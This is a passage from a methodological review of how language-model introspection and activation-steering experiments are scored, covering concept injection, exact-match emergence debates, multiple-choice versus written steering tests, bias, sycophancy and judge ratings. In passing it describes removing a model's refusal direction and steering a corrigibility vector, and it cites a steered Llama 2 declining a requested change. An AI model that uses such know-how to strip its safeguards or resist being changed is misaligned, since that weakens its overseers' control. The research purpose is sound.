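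At 1.05 bits of mutual information, most of the model's success in naming the injected concept came from two of the nine concepts. It gave the right answer a probability of 99.7% for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but it also favoured these two when another concept had been injected. The probability was only 0.4% for "cats" and 0.2% for "bread", although these were vgel's original examples. Averaged over all nine concepts, it was about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Mutual information doesn't measure whether answers are right. A model that always answered "truth" when fear was injected and "death" when love was injected would score as well for distinguishing fear from love as a model that named both correctly.

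The value was at least 0.52 bits with every prompt, which is still too high for a disturbance without content. A model that sensed only that something was odd would have no basis for choosing among the concepts. This result seems to conflict with the mismatch test on 14 models, in which the identity of the vector made no difference, but the two tests measure different things. The mismatch test checks whether the concept affects a yes/no answer, while the other lets the model compare its state with a list of candidates. An injected concept could persist in the cache and make the matching item on the list stand out without affecting whether the model says "yes".

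Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a signal without content could explain the yes/no shift, and that such a signal, together with the concept persisting, could explain all their results. The mutual information was highest on a prompt where detection was at chance, and across prompts it rose with detection in the 32-billion-parameter model but not significantly in the two larger ones. They also accept that a model might answer their vaguest question, whether some concept seems "particularly salient", simply because the concept is influencing it. They claim only that the model can report which intervention took place, not that it monitors its own states.

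### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is mainly about that distinction. The paper sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that goes beyond what the input alone provides, which the paper calls privileged access. Second, the report must come from a second-order computation, meaning the model represents something about its own representations instead of just using them. Sentiment analysis also relies on a model's hidden states, but the paper notes that nobody takes it as a sign of introspection.

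Some published tests fail the first condition. In one, the experimenters sorted sentences into two groups by the model's own activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. These classifiers did as well as the model or better. When the experimenters' labels no longer matched any property of the text, the model's accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the more common group. So high accuracy on labels taken from activations didn't require access to those activations.

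Concept injection meets the first condition by design, but "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that changes only the text. They preceded the description of the experiment with a statement that the model is obsessed with some concept and must relate everything to it.

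Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives on ordinary trials, when the only options were an injection or nothing. Taken at face value, this result would make Llama-3.1-70B considerably better at introspection than Claude. But both models also classified many gaslight trials as injections, which isn't clearly a mistake, since neither option described what had happened. Singh and colleagues then added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly chose "control trial". Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the two-option test and failed the three-option one.

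Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity fully accounts for the reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the prompt also changes the hidden states, so a model might have access to those states and be confused only about what altered them. They haven't tested whether their own signal distinguishes prompt changes from direct changes to the hidden states. The gaslight text is visible to the model, so a model that can't classify it correctly may instead have misunderstood the task.

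Success on the three-option test wouldn't prove that a model monitors its activations either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a simple rule that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule would detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in the sense they mean. Exposing it would require testing both injections that leave the length unchanged and long activations without an injection. Refining the logit measure can't replace these tests, because the rule and a true monitor would change the logits in the same way.

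### Vectors that work but look meaningless

An internal measure can also miss an effect that is easy to detect by counting answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as giving a word's plural or its opposite. To make one, he took the average activations on prompts with correct worked examples and subtracted the average activations on prompts with incorrect ones, using 15 examples of each kind. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. He tested 12 tasks on six models of seven to nine billion parameters.

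Many of the vectors worked very well. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, steering gave the right plural in every case and the right capital city 98% of the time, at the best layer and strength. Nadaf then converted the vectors into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the way a model converts its final activations into logits. The highest-scoring tokens formed no coherent set, even for vectors with an accuracy above 90%. If a vector worked by pointing towards the right answers, those tokens should have included them.

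A likely reason is that the vectors act early in the network. They worked best when Nadaf added them at layers 2 to 8, so most of the network still had to process them. He interprets them as instructions to carry out a computation, not as answers. Converting a vector to token scores assumes that it is already in the form the last layer uses, but a vector added at an early layer may not be.

The logit lens has the same weakness. After successful steering, it showed large changes in the intermediate layers of Mistral-7B but almost none in Llama and Gemma. Nadaf also applied it without steering, to see whether the right answer was already among the ten most likely tokens at some layer. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed his threshold of 10% accuracy even though the logit lens failed at every layer. In three others, the logit lens succeeded but steering missed the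 threshold.

Those ten cases are less surprising than they sound, because the logit lens gives the model's ordinary prediction at the last layer. A failure at every layer therefore means that the unsteered model wasn't about to give the answer. The threshold is also low, so the effect need not be strong in all ten. The incoherent projections of the most accurate vectors are a clearer warning. A researcher who screened the vectors by their token scores would have discarded some that produce the right answer more than nine times in ten.

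## Exact-match scores and success criteria with several parts

Many experiments count an answer as a success only if every part of it is right. A sum must have every digit correct, a program must pass all its tests, and a reply in Lindsey's test for injected thoughts must meet all four conditions. Such a score can stay at zero while the model gets better at every part, and then rise steeply.

### Thirty tokens, all of them right

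Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of an exact match is then

p^L

If an intervention raises p from 0.80 to 0.85 on a 30-token answer, the average number of wrong tokens falls by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, but exact match rises only from 0.12% to 0.76%. With 100 test items in each arm, the chance of seeing no exact matches is 88% without the intervention and 46% with it. About 41% of such experiments will therefore show zero exact matches in both arms, even though the intervention made every token more likely to be correct.

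| Probability that a token is right | Wrong tokens in 30, on average | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 33% | 0.12% |
| 0.85 | 4.5 | 44% | 0.76% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 59% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |

p rises in equal steps across the first four rows, and each step multiplies the 30-token score by five or six. The first step adds 0.6 percentage points and the third adds 17. The same arithmetic exaggerates damage to a good model. If disabling a component lowers p from 0.99 to 0.95, exact match falls from 74% to 21%, which makes the component look essential.

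Detecting the change in exact-match rate from 0.12% to 0.76% with 80% power takes about 1,700 items per arm. Detecting the same improvement by counting correct tokens takes about 900 tokens per arm, or 30 items, and somewhat more if errors tend to occur in the same answers. A model can also get most of its tokens right and still have no exact matches. Zero exact matches in 100 items puts an upper bound of about 3% on the exact-match rate, which is the rate expected from a model that gets 89% of its tokens right.

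Average token accuracy alone doesn't determine the exact-match rate, because real tokens aren't independent and equally hard. Variation in accuracy can raise or lower exact match even when the average stays the same. If half the items have a per-token accuracy of 70% and the other half 90%, the average is still 80%, but exact match is 2.1% instead of 0.12%, because the easy items supply nearly all the successes. If every item instead has 29 tokens at 99% and one at 1%, the average is 95.7% and exact match is 0.7%, compared with 27% if all 30 tokens had the average accuracy.

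### Emergent abilities

The best-studied case of this effect comes from research on scale, where the intervention is more training or a larger model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, the models in a family scored at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond that size. If abilities do arise this abruptly, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

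Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the metric creates the jump. Their argument starts from the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. Loss tends to fall smoothly with the number of parameters N, roughly as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the probability of an exact match over L tokens is e^(−L × loss). Halving the loss therefore changes the exact-match rate to its square root. With 30 tokens and a starting per-token probability of 0.80, three halvings raise the rate from 0.12% to 3.5%, then 19%, then 43%. If loss follows a power law in model size N, each halving requires multiplying N by the same factor. The model has not changed abruptly, even though the first score would look like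 zero on an ordinary test.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With accuracy as the metric but a larger test set, every model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected if a model gets each of L tokens right with probability p and the whole answer right with probability p^L.

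"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to study models that were not available to run. Claimed emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claims. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The paper also deliberately produced a jump in small image networks. These networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew, but when success required classifying a whole set of digits correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

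The arithmetic experiments are good evidence for the p^L account, though each curve has only four models, too few to show much about whether it is smooth. A model may also get a shorter edit distance from a partial skill, such as getting the first digit right, without being able to add. The p^L account also doesn't cover the multiple-choice grade, the metric behind most claims. That grade applies a threshold, much as greedy decoding does, and so hides progress.

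Schaeffer and colleagues are careful about the scope of their claim. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that the ones reported so far are probably products of the analysis. They add that a search over BIG-Bench's tasks, metrics and model families would turn up some jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.)

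### Keeping the criterion and measuring it more finely

Changing the metric leaves open what happens to the rate of complete success. Hu and colleagues measured that rate directly, with their method of sampling until an answer passes. If it takes K samples to get r passes, their estimate of the pass rate is r/K. From the same power law for loss, they derive

pass rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants fitted to the task and α is now positive. If this holds, plotting log(−log(pass rate)) against log N gives a straight line, which one can extend to larger models.

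They fitted the curve on models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%. The abstract highlights this result, which was the best of four. For models trained on a different mix of data, the prediction on the same problems was 3% too high. For guessing films from emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability, it was 19% too high. That is still a respectable forecast for a pass rate of 0.26%, which would probably have been recorded as zero on a test with one answer per question.

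Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, performance accelerated beyond what the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models didn't pass once in 100,000 samples, so the shape of the curve is unknown.

Requiring several parts to be right can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, success on all the steps together grows more slowly than the formula as models get larger. The easy steps improve first, and after that the hardest step determines how fast overall success grows. A joint criterion explains why accuracy appears to jump on a plot, but it predicts a straight line or a slowdown when researchers measure the same pass rates finely enough.

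They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as models grow. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the data more closely, but it also has more parameters. Each task had only 20 questions, and they call their validation of the idea superficial. Their sampling method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

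### Thresholds under continuous scores

The most direct reply to the metric explanation used multiple-choice tests. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their average loss on the training text instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. These four were the exam questions of MMLU (English) and C-Eval (Chinese), and the mathematical word problems of GSM8K in both languages.

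Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), summed over the options and averaged over questions. A lower score is better. The threshold remained under both measures.

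The Brier score improved before the threshold even though the models got no better at answering the questions. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. One that is always certain of a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, and before the threshold none of the models beat 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score to show that apparent jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a different metric. Some of the smooth improvement they found could also have come from lower confidence rather than better answers.

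Du and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the claim that continuous scores always remove a threshold. It doesn't test the exact-match account, because they didn't rescore the word problems, which need several correct steps and are where p^L should matter most. They also found a bend in the curve followed by gradual improvement, not a jump.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks of different sizes to add numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The training data had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Researchers usually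 train only one model at each size, so they could see a jump if one model came from the failing cluster and the next largest came from the successful one.

Because exact match could have produced the clusters, they repeated the analysis with a continuous score. One wrong token makes an answer fail exact match, so they took the loss on each answer's worst token and averaged it over answers. The two clusters still appeared with this score.

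The researchers found the same on MMLU with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and trained it further on mixtures of MMLU questions and news, with 80 random resets per mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. The losses at 10% also formed two clusters, and a test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 copies scored around chance or better.

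An MMLU score is thus itself a joint criterion, since the model must know the answer and give it in the required form. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps on MMLU to the format. The format might also explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, but their scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which is evidence against that explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

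### Where the debate stands in 2026

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. The survey's authors consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

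Evidence for real changes comes mostly from small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including KL divergence and word length, change abruptly at the same moment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows up on work by Zhao and colleagues, using fully trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten seeds per size. Abilities appeared abruptly at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task relies on.

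Forecasters have adopted continuous scores because they work. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based on likelihood make MMLU, HumanEval and three other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final model's computing power. This result may still be compatible with a threshold on MMLU, because a likelihood score can depend on the right answer alone, whereas the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues lost much of their signal because of those wrong options.

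A real jump in behaviour can occur without a jump in any single component. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads each developed gradually and their combined effect produced the abrupt change. A researcher who disables those heads one at a time could correctly find that each makes only a small contribution.

### Joint criteria in intervention studies

An intervention study with a joint criterion should report the rate for each part alongside the joint rate. Suppose a steering vector doubles the share of replies that name a concept, from 30% to 60%, but halves the share that are coherent, from 90% to 45%. If naming the concept and being coherent are independent, 27% of replies meet both conditions before and after steering, so the joint rate stays the same even though the vector had a large effect on both parts.

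If the joint rate does change, scoring its parts separately shows why. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the rate at which the model both detected an injected concept and named it correctly rose about fivefold. The whole gain came from the model reporting more injections. Detection alone rose about sixfold, while the share of detections with the right name fell from 43% to 38%, so the higher joint rate is not evidence that the model became better at recognising concepts.

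Listing the parts separately is better than averaging them. With 29 easy tokens and one hard one, perfecting the easy tokens would raise the average but take exact match only from 0.7% to 1%. Raising the hard token's accuracy from 1% to 50% would take exact match from 0.7% to 37%. The worst part matters most, which is why Zhao and colleagues' score uses the maximum loss rather than the mean.

Reporting more numbers also raises the chance of a false positive. With four independent parts, each tested at the 5% level, an intervention that does nothing has a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. Researchers should therefore name the main measure in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related objection to the metric explanation of emergence, because researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing the jump.

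The same paper argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that a smooth score may not predict it. This supports keeping the joint criterion when only complete success has value. A program that fails one of its tests may be useless to the person who asked for it, and a model leaks a password only if it gets every character right. A researcher who keeps that criterion needs enough samples to measure a small joint rate, or can sample answers until one passes, as Hu and colleagues did. With 100 answers of 30 tokens each, zero successes in both arms would mean only that complete success is still rare.

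## Steering measured by answer options, written answers and judges

Researchers usually test a steering vector in one of two formats. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the possible answers, and the score is how much steering changes the probability or logit difference of the option that shows the behaviour. In an open-ended test, the model writes an answer, and a person or an LLM judge grades it. A vector can appear to work in either format but not in the other.

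Pres and colleagues give an example with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. They told Llama 2 that they would like it to speak more formally and asked whether it authorised the change. When the prompt listed two options, the steered model picked "Yes, I authorize this change". Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization".

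Steering could change which option a model picks without changing its written answers for several reasons. A listed option is already in the prompt, so the model can select it with one token. In a written answer, the model has to produce the idea itself, and its trained habits shape the opening words. Steering vectors made from multiple-choice prompts may also carry information about the format. Steering can also change written answers without changing the choice of option. For example, a model can become more flattering in tone and emphasis but still pick the same option.

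### Scoring sentences that the model might have written

Pres and colleagues set four requirements for a test of steering:

- It uses an open-ended format, like the intended use.
- It takes account of the probabilities of the tokens, not just the text that came out.
- It allows comparison between behaviours. Counting words like "bride" works for a vector about weddings, but honesty has no such vocabulary.
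- It compares the steered model with the unsteered one, especially where the unsteered model doesn't already show the behaviour.

Their own measure works as follows:

1. Take 50 open-ended prompts. For each, GPT-4 writes one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering.
3. Rescale each model's values by the average of two numbers, the highest value among the opposite continuations and the lowest among the matching ones.
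4. Select the cases where the unsteered model's preference is weakest, which are the least likely matching continuations and the most likely opposite ones.
5. Report how much the matching group rose and how much the opposite group fell, on average.

These are the results for the weakest 25% of cases:

| Intervention | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposite continuations |
|---|---|---|
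| Inference-Time Intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hallucination vector, subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hallucination vector, added | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Corrigibility vector | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Myopia vector | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, did well. The other rows use Contrastive Activation Addition, which Pres and colleagues conclude works less well than previously reported. Adding the hallucination vector had inconsistent effects, the corrigibility vector shifted likelihoods erratically, and the myopia vector made nearly everything less likely. A sycophancy vector, which earlier researchers suspected of making the model less truthful, barely changed the relative likelihood of true and hallucinated sentences.

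The figures support "less well" but not complete failure. The myopia vector lowered the likelihood of the opposite continuations more than that of the matching ones, so the gap still moved 0.03 in the intended direction, compared with 0.16 for Inference-Time Intervention. Each group also contains only about a dozen sentences, a quarter of the 50 prompts. The selection step can also make a vector look more effective than it is. If steering only reshuffled the likelihoods, sentences chosen for being unlikely would tend to become more likely and those chosen for being likely would tend to become less so, which would count as success. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how large this effect is.

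The measure also scores sentences written by GPT-4 rather than by Llama 2, which might never produce them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Reassigning the letters

A multiple-choice gain is also ambiguous. If the vector comes from prompts where C always means "expected", it may push the model towards that meaning or just towards the letter C. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for.

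Their main data came from NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They labelled taboo A, normal B and expected C, recorded the activations just before the answer, and made vectors that point from one judgement to another. They then tested the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using all six ways of assigning the letters to the judgements.

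The table gives the average change in logit difference, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The middle column uses the letters originally assigned to the two judgements, and the last column uses their current letters.

| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
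| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Steering pushed the model toward the old letter under every new assignment, and under two of them it moved the model away from the intended meaning. Averaging the last column gives an estimate of meaning's contribution, because each judgement appears under each letter equally often across the six assignments, so any preference for particular letters cancels out. The average is about 1.0, compared with 4.63 under the original assignment. By this estimate, only about a fifth of the original gain came from the meaning.

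In this test each letter stayed in its own row, so the vector's effect might have depended on the row instead of the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the rows as well, and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models the old label mattered more than the old row. Most of the effect depended on the specific letters used. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers. Only in Qwen did the meaning have a bigger effect than the label in this larger test (2.20 against 1.55).

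The letter preference comes from where Gao and colleagues recorded the activations. Vectors recorded at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the question and the options, had almost none of it. In the original vectors, a component with 15% of the squared length produced 96% of the letter effect. They found this component by computing which directions in the activations change the letters' logits most.

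As a remedy, they also made a vector under each of the six assignments and averaged them. The gain under the original assignment fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the averaged vector did better than the original (3.91 against 2.85). Comparing the two vectors only in the original format would therefore have favored the vector that did worse with word answers.

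The result doesn't hold for every task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the effect of steering followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The choice of layer may explain some of that difference. Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers for Social Chemistry 101 than for NormBank, and when they steered at half depth on NormBank, meaning also slightly outweighed the letter.

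### The same vectors in writing

Gao and colleagues then took three published vectors for Llama 2 and compared their effects in both formats. Three LLM judges scored 918 written answers from 0 to 10, and the table uses the median judge's score. On a sample of 180 answers, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of people who didn't know which answers came from a steered model.

| Vector and model | Change in log-likelihood margin of the matching option | Change in written answers, in points |
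|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination, 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal, 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal, 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

Only the hallucination vector in the larger model and the sycophancy vector in the smaller one had effects on written answers that were clearly different from zero. When the results are averaged over both models, the hallucination vector seems to work in both formats, but its effect on written answers comes almost entirely from the larger model.

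A preference for a particular answer letter can't explain this mismatch, because swapping the letters of the two options left the gains for hallucination and refusal nearly unchanged, at 94% to 110% of their original size. The written test used twice the steering strength of the multiple-choice test, which makes the absence of an effect on refusal more surprising. A floor or ceiling effect might explain it. For one judge, GPT-5.1, the average refusal effect was 0.00, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which would happen if every answer scored at the same end of the scale with and without steering. Steering could then have made refusal more likely without changing the scores.

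Steering can work well in free text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while they summarised conversations, news and scientific articles. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment score of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2, while a prompt asking for optimism gave 0.27. Steering may have worked in free text partly because the vectors were made from pairs of ordinary texts rather than lettered options, and because topic and sentiment depend largely on word choice.

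Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength was high enough to damage the text, and the models then often repeated toxic words in loops. A toxicity classifier would rate these loops as toxic, making the steering appear successful. Strengths above 2 also led to invented facts and then to repetition for the other properties, so text quality needs to be scored alongside the target property.

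### A bias score that falls when the model stops answering

A gain can also come from something other than the behaviour the score is named after. BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes, asks questions about two people from different groups and offers a third option, "unknown". In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't settle the matter, so "unknown" is correct. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the score for these questions is a product:

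bias score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

An answer here means any choice other than "unknown". A model that always chooses "unknown" scores zero, and steering that makes a model choose "unknown" more often lowers the score even if its remaining answers are as biased as before. In the other half of BBQ, where the text contains the answer, the score leaves out "unknown" and so depends only on the answers given.

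Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B by removing a direction that separates stereotyped from non-stereotyped answers. The score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average, while the other score fell in only eight, by 0.020 on average. They also checked 1,500 questions whose text gives the answer, so "unknown" is always wrong. Steering changed the model's choice to "unknown" in 20.8% of them.

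The ambiguous score can mislead because it multiplies the share of questions the model answers by the preference among those answers. On the questions about religion, the score barely moved, from 0.075 to 0.072, even though the model became more biased when it answered. The share of questions answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%, while the preference among the answers rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

The same division shows that religion was unusual. In the other ten categories the preference also fell, mostly by a lot, so the ambiguous score dropped not only because the model answered less often. Li and colleagues found that the answer rate accounted for more than half of the change in only 17% of 99 configurations.

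The score for the unambiguous questions is a poor check on this, because it averaged just 0.016 before steering and had almost no room to improve. A lower score also isn't always better, since a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction. The score moved closer to zero in only four of the 11 categories.

How much the answer rate matters depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score for ambiguous questions did not change in any of six categories, and the answer rate hardly changed in five, but the score for unambiguous questions fell in all six. Reporting only the score for ambiguous questions would have made the intervention look like a failure.

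### Agreement with flattery and with facts

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, usually count how often a model agrees with the user's opinion before and after steering. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) instead presented both sides of each of 25 topics in separate conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed with the reverse, so its high agreement rate alone did not show sycophancy. On other topics, such as cats and dogs, it agreed with either opinion.

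Buchan made a vector that points from agreeing replies towards disagreeing ones and added it at layer 8. On the topics where the model agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% or 20%. (The paper gives both figures. The 14% goes with a starting rate of 96%, which six topics can't average if one of them starts at 55%, so it probably leaves that topic out.)

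If the test had used only the false side of each factual topic, the vector would have seemed to leave factual answers unchanged. The model agreed with false statements less than 6% of the time before steering, so that rate could hardly fall.

Buchan considers whether the vector simply pushes every answer towards "no", and rejects this because flattery and true statements started at similar rates but fell by very different amounts. But similar rates near 100% can come from very different logits. Suppose the model prefers "yes" by 3 logits on cats and dogs and by 10 on the shape of the Earth. It then agrees 95% of the time on the first and nearly 100% on the second, and 20 trials are often too few to show the difference. Lowering both by 5 logits takes the first to 12% and leaves the second at 99%. A uniform push towards "no" could therefore produce much of the pattern.

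Other findings in the study fit this reading. The model represents the two kinds of agreement in different parts of its activation space, but the vector points equally towards both. The model's readiness to agree with both sides of a topic predicted how far its agreement would fall, but Buchan notes that this readiness may just measure how shallow the agreement is. Reading the logits before steering would settle the question.

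### What a judge's rating registers

Written answers need a grader, and researchers can record an LLM judge's opinion at different resolutions. Suppose the judge rates how much initiative an answer shows, from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a pass. The judge gives each possible rating a probability:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most likely rating | Pass or fail | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
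| Without steering | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 2 | fail | 2.25 |
| With steering | 5% | 50% | 35% | 10% | 2 | fail | 2.50 |

The expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability, rises by a quarter of a point, while the most likely rating stays at 2 and the label stays at "fail". Over many answers, these two coarser scores would usually change too, because some answers lie close to a boundary, but detecting the change would take more answers.

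In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used expected ratings to measure how steering one behaviour changes 66 others. They steered three open models at five strengths on 96 prompts, and the judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours. The design could detect changes as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about the size of the shift in the table. Random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007.

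With this resolution, Ong and colleagues found that each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. Most of the variation lay along a single axis from brief to elaborate answers. When a judge scores a steered model higher on initiative, the gain may therefore be part of a general shift towards fuller answers, and a study that rates only initiative can't show whether it is.

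A finer rating isn't necessarily more valid. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a human rater varied widely across 15 behaviours, with 20 test answers each. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours. Two judges can agree because they misidentify a behaviour in the same way, and the precision of the expected rating doesn't correct that error.

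An expected rating also doesn't show how the judge's probabilities are distributed. A value of 2.5 can mean that the probability is split evenly between 2 and 3, or between 1 and 4. If steering only makes an answer harder to grade, the probabilities may spread out, which would raise a low expected rating and lower a high one. The step from 1 to 2 may also not be equal to the step from 3 to 4, which is why Ong and colleagues compare the order of the effects and not their exact sizes.

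Judges that output a single number differ in how finely they score. In the written tests of the Llama 2 vectors, Claude used all 11 points of the scale, while Gemini mostly used the values described in the instructions. A slight improvement could therefore change Claude's score but not Gemini's.

### AxBench and its harmonic mean

AxBench, a benchmark for steering by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), combines several ratings into one. An LLM judge gives each written answer 0, 1 or 2 for three qualities: whether it contains the intended concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

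score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Only five scores are possible: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

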